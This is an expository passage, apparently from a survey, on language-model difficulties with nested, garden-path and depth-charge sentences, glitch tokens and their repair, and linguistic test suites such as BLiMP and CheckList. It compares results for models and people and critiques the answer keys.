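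| Model | Questions | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Easy | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Medium | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hard | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Easy | 54.6 | 32.7 | 79.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Medium | 46.7 | 34.1 | 75.8 | 56.0 |
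| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hard | 7.2 | 6.2 | 32.7 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Easy | 45.6 | 20.1 | 89.5 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Medium | 55.6 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Hard | 18.8 | 16.8 | 51.4 | 34.3 |

The effect is largest on the easy questions about who did what, where a suitable verb is most tempting. But part of the gap may arise because the implausible sentences contain many long or unusual verbs, such as "lane-split past" and "blared the siren at". When several of these appear in a row, it is harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins.

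The paper's best-known figure is a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers describe it as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of six depths and six question types. The detailed scores do not fit this description. They combine the question types in pairs, which gives 18 gaps with a mean of 7.7 points, and only three exceed 20 points.

The figure is probably the difference between the median score on plausible sentences and the median score on implausible ones. Suppose a model scores 90, 60 and 20 on three kinds of question about plausible sentences, and 88, 33 and 20 on the implausible versions. The gaps are 2, 27 and 0, so the median gap is 2, but the difference between the medians, 60 and 33, is 27. The average gap is a better measure of how much plausibility matters.

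### Reasoning about nested sentences

Written reasoning helped all three models with the deepest sentences. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it almost removed the effect of plausibility on easy questions, but the other two models still did clearly better on plausible sentences.

The hard questions remained difficult, but their low scores are weak evidence of trouble with syntax. With one embedded clause and no reasoning, Claude correctly answered 99.2% of the easy questions about plausible sentences, so it had evidently understood who did what, but only 44.5% of the hard ones. One hard question asks for the consequence of the mailman's involvement, and the answer key gives "the dog barked". A reader could just as well answer that the dog was startled, and the sentence does not state that the dog barked because it was startled.

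Reasoning sometimes lowered scores on simpler material. On medium questions about implausible sentences with one embedded clause, Claude's score fell from 95.0% to 82.5% and Gemini's from 100% to 80.0%. The question that asks for a count of entities may have contributed to the drop. In one sentence about a lawyer, a judge and a mayor, the lawyer prepares "his case". Every reasoning model counted four entities, while the answer key gives three. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute some of these answers to overthinking, but four is defensible because the case can be counted as an entity.

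Gemini made a clearer error in another example, an implausible sentence about five people in which the grammar makes a teacher read rights to a mailman. In its written reasoning, Gemini shifted three verbs to the people they suit, so that the photographer photographed, the police officer read rights and the teacher lectured. Asked who read rights to the mailman, it found no such event and gave no answer. The researchers classify this as a refusal to report something odd, but the reasoning suggests that Gemini misread the sentence, a mistake that the design of the sentences invites. Claude reached the correct answer in 601 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 in 3,498.

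The researchers also ran a pilot with 24 volunteers, each of whom read one sentence. On plausible sentences, people scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% as the number of embedded clauses rose from one to four. Each figure comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, so the irregular pattern may reflect the choice of sentences. The pilot is too small to show that people handle plausibility differently from models.

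### Seven kinds of difficult sentence

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* gives people and models the same questions. It covers more kinds of sentence and far more models: 31, the newest of which is GPT-5, from 2025. Four of the seven structures are types of garden-path sentence. In "The complex houses married soldiers", for example, "houses" looks like a noun but is the verb.

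The depth-charge sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" is difficult because of its negations. An injury "too trivial to be ignored" would be so trivial that nobody could ignore it. The sentence literally means that no head injury is like this, so people can ignore them all. Most readers think it means the opposite, which makes more sense.

The other two structures are sentences with two embedded clauses and sentences with two similar nouns that a reader may confuse, such as "banker" and "barber".

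Each difficult sentence has a plain version that avoids the difficulty, such as "The policeman saw that the lights were off". The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct for people and for GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort.

| Difficult sentence | Expected answer | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, low, plain version | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | He did not hunt the deer | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
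| The complex houses married soldiers | There are no complex houses | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | He did not see the lights | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | The chef did not hire anyone | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | You can ignore head injuries | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | The teacher is the person the student liked | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
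| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | The barber did not climb it | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the other three structures. Higher effort raised its overall average to about 89%, and nearly all of the improvement came from the garden-path sentences.

The researchers suggest that nested clauses and similar nouns strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while a garden-path sentence requires a reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They have not tested this explanation, but it would fit Hanna and Mueller's finding, described earlier, that features for both readings of such a sentence can be active in a model at once.

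### Scores below chance

Random guessing on a yes/no question gives about 50% accuracy. GPT-5's 46.8% is close to that, but people's 13.3% on the hunting sentence is far below it, which means they consistently preferred "yes".

In the published examples, the expected answer is "no" for every garden-path question and "yes" for the depth-charge question, which tests stacked negation. A model that tends to answer "yes" will therefore score badly on garden paths and well on depth-charge sentences, whether or not it understands them. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, had this pattern of scores, with 30 to 35% on the four kinds of garden path and 80% on depth-charge sentences. On the depth-charge sentences, o3, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2025, scored only 64% at low effort.

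A leaning towards "no" has the reverse effect. The instruction-trained Llama 3.2 11B averaged 65.7% on garden paths and 33% on depth-charge sentences. Llama 3.2 90B scored 33.3% on garden paths, which makes the larger model look worse. But a leaning towards "no" cannot help on the sentences with two embedded clauses, which are tested with "who" questions. On those, the 90B model scored 88% and the 11B model 61%.

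Comparing each difficult sentence with its plain version removes much of this distortion, since a general bias toward "yes" or "no" affects both. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 32% on depth-charge sentences and 78% on plain ones such as "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored". The plain version has the same strange meaning and expected answer, so GPT-4o's difficulty must come largely from the way the depth-charge sentence combines "no" and "too", and not just from the implausibility of its meaning.

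### More than one defensible answer

The plain versions also show that some of the expected answers are doubtful. At low effort, GPT-5 averaged only 64.5% on the plain versions of the four garden-path structures, even though these contain no garden path. The garden path lowered its score by another 18 points.

For the hunting sentence, GPT-5 did slightly worse on the plain version. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), who had used the same items in an earlier study, acknowledge in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily". The man may well have been hunting the deer that ran into the woods, yet "Yes" counted as wrong. In another item, a memo neared completion while a secretary typed, and it would be strange to conclude that the secretary was typing something else.

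The policeman sentence has a similar problem. Somebody who notices that the lights are off has normally looked at them, so "yes" is a reasonable reply. Other items with the same structure are much clearer. Someone who reads "The president declared war was not an option" has no reason to think that the president declared war. An average over both kinds of item mixes misreadings with sensible inferences.

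The sentence about the chef is better evidence. GPT-5 almost always answered correctly when the sentence made clear that somebody else had hired the chef, but its accuracy fell 33 points with the shorter wording. Its accuracy fell similarly, by 35 points, for the sentence about the complex. The plain versions leave little room for a different answer, so these errors depend on the structure.

Amouyal and colleagues also tested a type of verb that leaves only one correct answer. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself, not the dog. The table compares people with Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, again in percentages of expected answers.

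| Opening of the sentence | People, garden path | People, plain version | Gemma 2, garden path | Gemma 2, plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer | 13.3 | 19.8 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| While the man hunted the child | 48.0 | 56.0 | 36.4 | 55.0 |
| While the boy washed the dog | 30.4 | 63.7 | 20.3 | 46.2 |

With "washed", the garden path lowered people's scores by 33 points and Gemma's by 26. With "hunted", the garden path affected scores much less than whether the man was likely to hunt the deer or the child. Both a sentence's structure and the plausibility of its parts therefore influenced people and the model in the same direction.

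The best model in that study, o1-preview from 2024, averaged 78%. Requests for paraphrases and pictures gave similar results. For the sentence about washing, the image generator DALL-E 3 incorrectly drew a boy washing a dog, although it drew the plain version correctly.

"No" is also a sensible answer to a question about a depth-charge sentence. A doctor who says that no head injury is too trivial to be ignored almost certainly means that patients should ignore none of them. Answers are scored against the literal meaning, but a helpful assistant would do better to respond to the intended one. GPT-5's score of 83%, compared with 28% for people, therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is better at understanding what speakers mean.

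### Reading word by word

People and models took these tests under different conditions. Each person saw only one test sentence, shown one word at a time, and could not look back. Each word appeared for 0.4 seconds, followed by a blank screen for 0.1 seconds. People then had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The models received the complete sentence and the question together, along with four worked examples of other sentences.

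These conditions lowered the human scores. On plain sentences with verbs like "washed", Amouyal and colleagues found 64% accuracy, compared with 86% in earlier experiments. They suggest that participants in the earlier experiments had learned from seeing many sentences. Their own participants answered 95.4% of simpler questions correctly, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, so inattention alone doesn't explain the lower scores. The results show how people cope with one quick reading, but provide little evidence of how they would answer with the sentence on paper.

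Having the complete sentence helps a model less than one might expect. In a model that reads from left to right, the vectors at "the deer" contain no information from "ran", which comes later, and the model does not go back to change them, so any correction has to happen at later positions. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, which reads in both directions, also misinterpreted garden-path sentences in an experiment by Irwin and colleagues, cited by Amouyal and colleagues.

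In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared small, older models that read only from left to right with ones that also see the words to the right. They used surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is higher for less expected words. For 100 pairs of sentences, they measured how much the garden path increased surprisal at the word that rules out the first reading. The average increase was 3.09 for the two left-to-right models, both versions of GPT-2, and 1.32 for the three other models.

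The difference was greatest for sentences like the one about hunting, at 6.18 against 2.51. The two kinds of model calculate surprisal differently, so the researchers warn against comparing the numbers directly. Results also varied widely among the models that use context on both sides of a word. BERT and RoBERTa showed a clear effect on these sentences, while DeBERTa showed practically none.

Difficulty at one word does not show whether the reader recovers. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much longer people spend on a word as its surprisal rises, then used this estimate to predict reading times for garden-path sentences. They did this with 409 sets of surprisal values from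 language models.

The predictions were good when readers moved straight on but failed when readers went back to an earlier part of the sentence. In the first case, the ambiguity slowed people by 17 milliseconds at the decisive word, and GPT-2's surprisal predicted 12. In the second, at the word after the decisive one, the ambiguity added 584 milliseconds to the time people spent before moving on, but no model predicted more than 29. Larger models with more training data predicted even smaller effects.

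Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures the routine part of reading but not the effort of noticing and repairing a mistake. A model can therefore predict the next word well without its surprisal values indicating that a sentence will mislead a human reader. The researchers did not ask the models any questions, so their results do not show how well the models understood the sentences. Written reasoning lets a model go over a sentence again, much as readers do when they look back, which may be why GPT-5 gained so much from it on garden-path sentences.

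### Grammatical knowledge and the wording of questions

A longer-running dispute is over whether wrong answers show that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences, covering eight grammatical phenomena, were grammatically correct. They asked about each sentence ten times. The models were two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT.

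The models gave the expected answer in 57% of cases, not far above chance, and replied "yes" 75% of the time. One model, text-davinci-003, replied "yes" 89% of the time, so it accepted nearly all the correct sentences and most of the faulty ones. When a sentence was repeated ten times, an average of about two answers differed from the majority. Dentella and colleagues argue that a speaker who has learned a rule applies it consistently, and that these models therefore lack a human-like command of language.

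Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that people can know a language without being able to explain its rules. Asking a model whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" also tests whether it understands that phrase. They made a minimal pair from each sentence and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two versions. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding.

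People also did badly on centre embedding, scoring 47.1%. One of the faulty sentences begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and ends "was stolen later". It has no verb for what the athlete did, which is easy to overlook. The higher a sentence's probability under a model relative to its partner's, the more people accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the original test with the exact instructions that the human participants had received, which asked for one of two letters. The preference for "yes" disappeared in text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but not in text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original answer key. The two older models stayed near chance, so the original wording does not fully explain their poor results.

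The answer key was open to question, as in the comprehension tests. It treated "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of this type.

The reply makes it hard to argue that these models had not learned the grammar, but it does not make their answers any more reliable. Users see a model's answer, not the probabilities behind it, and Hanna and Mueller's work inside models, described earlier, found that the two can depend on different features. A model can also prefer the grammatical sentence without knowing what it means, as the small models trained on "let alone" showed.

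Another weakness of raw probabilities is that a sentence can be improbable without being wrong. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025), GPT-2 and Gemma 2 distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical centre embedding by probability, but less sharply than native speakers did. Wang suggests that the models confuse rare constructions with ungrammatical ones. Comparing matched pairs reduces this problem, but someone with only one unfamiliar sentence has nothing to compare it with.

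### Errors with and without a pattern

Reasoning does not always correct a regular error and can even create one. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from 2025, lost 26 points on average when its reasoning was switched on. Its scores on the four kinds of garden path fell to between 1% and 14%, and its score on sentences with two similar nouns fell from 52% to 6%. Yet its score on depth-charge sentences rose from 51% to 92%. The simplest explanation is that the model now answered "yes" to almost everything, which would make most of its answers predictable without knowing what the sentences meant.

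Larger models in the same family generally benefited from reasoning. It raised Qwen3 32B's average by 18 points, but made no difference on sentences like the one about hunting. Qwen3 8B gained 23 points on sentences with similar nouns and lost 27 on the hunting type. If reasoning led the model to conclude that the man probably was hunting the deer, its answer would be marked wrong.

The errors on implausible sentences in CenterBench are also often predictable from which verb suits each noun. Errors on garden-path sentences are predictable too, because the wrong answer is usually the reading that the opening words suggest. The low-sensitivity bias described earlier may contribute when a single decisive word fails to change the answer, but these tests cannot separate its effect from that of familiar word combinations in the training data.

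Neither size nor plausibility accounts for some other results. On sentences with two embedded clauses, three small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1 in 2025 scored 59%, 25% and 66%, from smallest to largest. With reasoning, the middle model's score rose to 86%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 69% on these sentences at low effort, while o3-mini scored 97%. The format of the prompt might explain these differences, since a model can understand a sentence and still fail to give a usable answer.

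Dentella and colleagues observed another kind of irregularity, in which the same model gave different answers to the same question. They used the default settings, so the random choice of the next word may have caused this.

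## Glitch tokens in released models

In 2023, users noticed that GPT-4 could not repeat the string " davidjl" and answered "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" instead. As Willison (2023) explains in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, the string has its own token in the model's vocabulary. The token may come from the Reddit user davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times in a forum about counting. Glitch tokens like this one are the clearest edge cases found in released models, because a single vocabulary entry triggers the failure.

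### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. Developers run this algorithm on a sample of text before training the model. It starts with single characters or bytes, joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "on" five times, "zone" four times and "zonal" once. The letters "o" and "n" appear side by side ten times, more than any other pair, so the first merge joins them into "on". The second merge joins "z" and "on", which appear side by side five times, into "zon". The third joins "zon" and "e", which appear side by side four times, into "zone". To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

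The token "zon" stays in the vocabulary, although the tokenizer now uses it only for "zonal". If "zonal" is missing from the model's training text, the token never appears in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives a real example from GPT-2, whose vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan".

A string can also enter the vocabulary because the sample differs from the text the model later trains on. Heavy repetition in one document is enough. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a code model, to a document that repeats an extremely long variable name. Developers also reuse tokenizers from older models, which makes the mismatch worse. The table shows how many glitch tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed among the roughly 1,000 most suspicious tokens in each model.

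| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2, reused with different training text | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2, reused with different training text | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX, built from the model's own training text | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX, reused with different training text | 178 |

### Why the embedding stays untrained

In each training step, the embedding e of a token changes according to

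e ← (1 − ηλ)e − ηg,

where η is the size of the step, λ the strength of weight decay and g the gradient. If the token does not occur in the text for that step, g is zero as far as the input is concerned, and only weight decay acts on the embedding. With ηλ = 0.00003, for example, 100,000 steps without the token shrink its embedding to about 5% of its original length. The vector never acquires any information about the string's letters or meaning.

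Many models have a second set of embeddings for the output. At every position, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others. It only lowers the score of a token that is never correct, so the model learns not to produce that token. Repeating a glitch token is difficult because the model can't easily output the token itself, and the token's input vector doesn't encode which other tokens would spell the same string.

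A rare word usually doesn't have this problem because the tokenizer splits it into several common tokens. This may be one reason rare words did so little harm in the minimal-pair tests described earlier.

### From single discoveries to systematic searches

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins published the first well-known reports of glitch tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". By April 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues had analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models, three of them commercial, in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*.

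A month later, Land and Bartolo introduced a search for glitch tokens that starts from a model's weights. If the input and output embeddings are separate, they look for unusually short input embeddings. If the embeddings are shared, they look for ones that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested each candidate with prompts that make an ordinary token easy to repeat, and confirmed it as a glitch token if its probability stayed below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. They found 556 in Llama 3 8B, or 0.43% of its vocabulary.

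OLMo's training data is public, so these measurements could be compared with how often each token occurred in training. The measurements correlated strongly with token frequency over the whole range of frequencies. A developer can therefore find most of the badly trained tokens without waiting for a user to run into one.

The weights of commercial models are usually secret, but the models can be tested with strings from open models that use the same tokenizer. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. Claude 2.1 also had trouble with some candidates from its own tokenizer, but none of them affected the Claude 3 models.

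### How many tokens fail

In October 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues published much higher figures in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. In one example, a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token. The second answer was wrong but fluent, so a user could easily have believed it.

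The counting test probably inflates the totals. A model receives a token as one vector, and ordinary text rarely mentions how many characters a word has, so a model can miscount the letters of a word that it otherwise uses correctly. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passed the test, so the models can count in general. But the characters in some well-trained tokens may be harder to count, for instance because the tokens are long.

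The researchers also calculated the totals under stricter definitions:

| A token counts as faulty if the model fails to | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |
| repeat it or spell it | 16,579 (12.93%) | 23,706 (9.55%) |
| repeat it | 11,733 (9.15%) | 16,884 (6.80%) |

Even the strictest figure for Llama-3.1-8B is about 21 times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed in its predecessor. The studies' different criteria explain more of this gap than Land and Bartolo's decision to test only the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They required the token's probability to be below 1% and left out incomplete pieces of characters, whereas Tang and colleagues included such pieces and counted any wrong answer. Testing more tokens made little difference in OLMo, where the number confirmed rose only from 175 to 191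 when Land and Bartolo tested almost the whole vocabulary. Their lower figure is a better estimate of severe undertraining, while Tang and colleagues' figure measures how often models make mistakes with isolated tokens.

### Repair by splitting the token differently

Tang and colleagues first tried to repair faulty tokens by having the tokenizer skip the merges that create them. This repaired 36.82% of the faulty tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it damaged 9.73% and 6.48% of the normal ones. For example, the tokenizer uses the faulty token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Without it, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B fails the tests on them.

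Their final method leaves the tokenizer alone. After the tokenizer has split a text, a small program looks for known faulty tokens and replaces each with a series of normal tokens that spell the same string. To find a good replacement in advance, the researchers ranked the possible splits and tried up to eight of them on 12 test prompts. They scored each split as

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02A/8,

where P is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token, F the number of failures the split corrects, R the number of new failures it causes, and A the number of tokens it adds. Suppose that P is 4 and a split adds two tokens. If it corrects seven failures but causes one, its score is 0.58 − 0.50 − 0.005, or about 0.08. If it corrects only six and causes none, it scores 0.495 and is the better choice. A split needed a score above 0.05 and had to pass further tests before the program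 could use it.

Across the ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the faulty tokens on average. Undoing only the last merge, and only for faulty tokens, repaired 38 to 44% of them in the three models where the researchers tried it. Splitting the tokens into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%, so models also have trouble with some unusual splits of familiar text.

The program replaces only tokens on its list, so by design no normal token got worse. The researchers therefore also checked whether a replacement affects how a model handles the text around it. When they asked three models about words near a repaired token, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

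The prompts used to choose a split resembled the final tests, which may have raised the repair rate. The improvement was smaller on other tasks. Tang and colleagues asked five models to answer questions about names containing faulty tokens, copy whole sentences and complete computer code. With the repair, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

### What the repair implies about the cause

The repair changes only the vectors that enter the first layer, not the weights, the number of layers or the activation functions. If a network handles a string correctly once it is split into different tokens, depth and non-linearity cannot be sufficient causes of the failure. Together with Land and Bartolo's comparison of embeddings and training frequencies, this suggests that the failure comes from a lack of training examples for the token.

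The evidence is weaker for tokens that failed only the spelling or counting test. Splitting a token into shorter pieces makes its letters easier to identify, so this could help even if the original token was well trained. But the average repair rate was still 82.24% for tokens that the models could not repeat.

*GlitchProber* (2024) found abnormal activity in the attention and feed-forward blocks when models processed glitch tokens, and repaired some of the failures by adjusting values in the middle layers. A faulty input vector would probably cause such activity, so the finding does not show that the layers are defective. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, this method repaired only 24.63% of the tokens on average.

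Larger models, which also have more layers, did not consistently have more glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B and 32 in Llama 2 70B, but 3,161 in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B.

The layers may still affect which wrong answer the model gives. A developer can use short embeddings to identify tokens that are likely to fail, but not to predict whether the model will turn " davidjl" into "jndl" or "JDL".

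### Reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in current models, and cite one online report for each of GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Only the GPT-5 report is good evidence.

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the public weights of GPT-oss to find tokens with unusual embeddings, then tried them on GPT-5, which shares most of its vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam. Finke also asked it to translate about 50 Chinese tokens, four times each, and GPT-5 failed all four times on about 40% of them. Claude 4, from another developer, always answered correctly, so the strings were not too difficult. A reader objected that an embedding's length depends on many factors. This weakens Finke's conclusions about the training data, but the failures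 can be seen directly in GPT-5's answers.

The source for glitch tokens in GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Glitch tokens can cause such loops, but so can other faults, so a loop alone is weak evidence of a glitch token. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, for example, a user of the programming tool Cursor described how Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the ordinary word "are" about a thousand times. The reply called this a known issue that had also affected other models.

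According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), Claude Opus 5 responded strangely to the words "see the below" followed by a dash, as if it were continuing the user's message. The trigger was not a faulty vocabulary entry. Only some of the readers who tried could reproduce the behaviour, and some found that the trigger had stopped working on Claude's website.

The blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) studied a related fault in about 1,370 requests, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. A message of three hyphens, a common divider in text files, often led the model to write a whole document. This happened in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts without any instructions, but in none of 24 with a short instruction saying that the model was chatting with a user. The model apparently treated the message as an unfinished document, which is a problem with the prompt's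 format rather than an undertrained token.

### What field reports can show

A report proves that a failure exists if it gives the exact prompt, the model version and a result that others can reproduce. Without these details, it is hard to tell what caused strange output. In February 2024, for example, ChatGPT gave many users meaningless answers, which OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced to code that calculated wrong results on some graphics processors.

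Reports also can't show how often users encounter failures, because nobody counts the conversations in which nothing went wrong. People search for odd strings and share the strangest results, while a plausible error like the one about "fortawesome" may go unnoticed.

Tang and colleagues measured how often faulty tokens occur in four general benchmarks and how often they change the answer. Across the ten models, 1.9% of the items contained a faulty token by their broad definition. The program replaced at least one token in 489 cases, which corrected five answers and made two correct ones wrong. But when the researchers inserted randomly chosen faulty tokens into questions, copying tasks and code, the original models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. These failures are therefore common when a task depends on the faulty token, but few benchmark items depend on one.

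The risk varies with the kind of text. Faulty tokens occurred in 7.6% of the programming problems but only 0.6% of the school mathematics problems. Benchmarks are also not a sample of what people type. Someone who writes in Abkhaz, or whose code uses the "fortawesome" library, may encounter the same faulty token every day.

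## Test suites for rare constructions and edge cases

The pattern in "a beautiful five days" made up 0.02% of the utterances in the BabyLM corpus. A random sample of 10,000 sentences from similar text would contain about two examples, with a 14% chance of containing none. A model that got every example wrong would lose about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. A researcher would need about 2.5 million sentences to collect 500 examples.

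Searching a large corpus works for simple patterns but less well for complex syntax. Linzen points out that automatic parsers, which work out a sentence's grammatical structure, are less accurate on the complex sentences researchers want to find. Natural sentences also contain accidental clues. After "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", a model can choose "bark" over "barks" just because parks don't bark.

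Researchers therefore often write the test sentences themselves. Collections of such sentences are called test suites or challenge sets. Belinkov and Glass cite some from as early as 1990, when developers used them to test machine translation. HANS and CenterBench, described earlier, are recent examples.

### Grammatical test suites

Several of the experiments described earlier used BLiMP, a standard test suite for English grammar. To build it, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019, *BLiMP*) wrote templates for 67 types of minimal pair. A program then generated 1,000 pairs per type by filling the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries, labelled so that it could choose words that fit together. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and almost the same words, so a difference in their probabilities should come mainly from the grammar.

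The researchers then had twenty native speakers judge each of five pairs from every type. A type stayed in the suite if the majority chose the intended sentence in at least four of the five pairs. Two further types failed this check. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the categories.

| Category | Faulty example | Counts of five-word sequences | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
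| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew at most six guys | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Limits on forming questions | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 categories | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall, but its scores on individual categories ranged from 70.6% to 99.6%, so a test suite is most useful when researchers report each category separately.

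BLiMP's templates can produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises the low variety of structures. BLiMP mostly covers phenomena from syntax textbooks, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model can handle rarer patterns.

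### CheckList

A minimal pair tests which of two sentences a model scores higher, but a developer may need to know whether the model performs a task correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows ideas from software testing. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each.

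| Test type | What it checks | Example for classifying sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple inputs with known answers | "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral |
| Invariance | An edit that should leave the answer unchanged | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about flights |
| Directional | An edit that should move the answer a known way, if at all | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive |

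Templates make it easy to write many examples. For instance, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with five negations, ten verbs and 20 things gives 1,000 sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services from 2019 and two research models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table shows the percentage of examples each one failed in some of the minimum functionality tests.

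| Example | Expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is a private aircraft | Neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| This aircraft is not private | Neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| The food is not poor | Positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
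| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great | Negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The first two rows show why a test needs a plain control sentence. BERT failed 98.4% of the negated neutral sentences, but it failed 94.6% of the plain ones too, because its training data had only positive and negative labels. Its problem was with neutral sentences in general. Amazon's failure rate rose from 4.8% on the plain sentences to 74.2% on the negated ones, so negation caused most of its failures.

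Ordinary test data had not revealed these problems. On film reviews that contained a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. These systems are old, and their failure rates can't be applied to current models.

The method also helps people think of tests. In an experiment, 18 people with experience in language technology each spent two hours testing BERT on another task. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 serious faults, while those given a list of abilities to test found 5.5. A third group, given both the list and templates, found 6.2. This group produced an average of 198 examples per test, compared with five for the group with only the list.

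### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) started from existing test items instead of templates. Experts made small edits to an item, usually changing its correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right.

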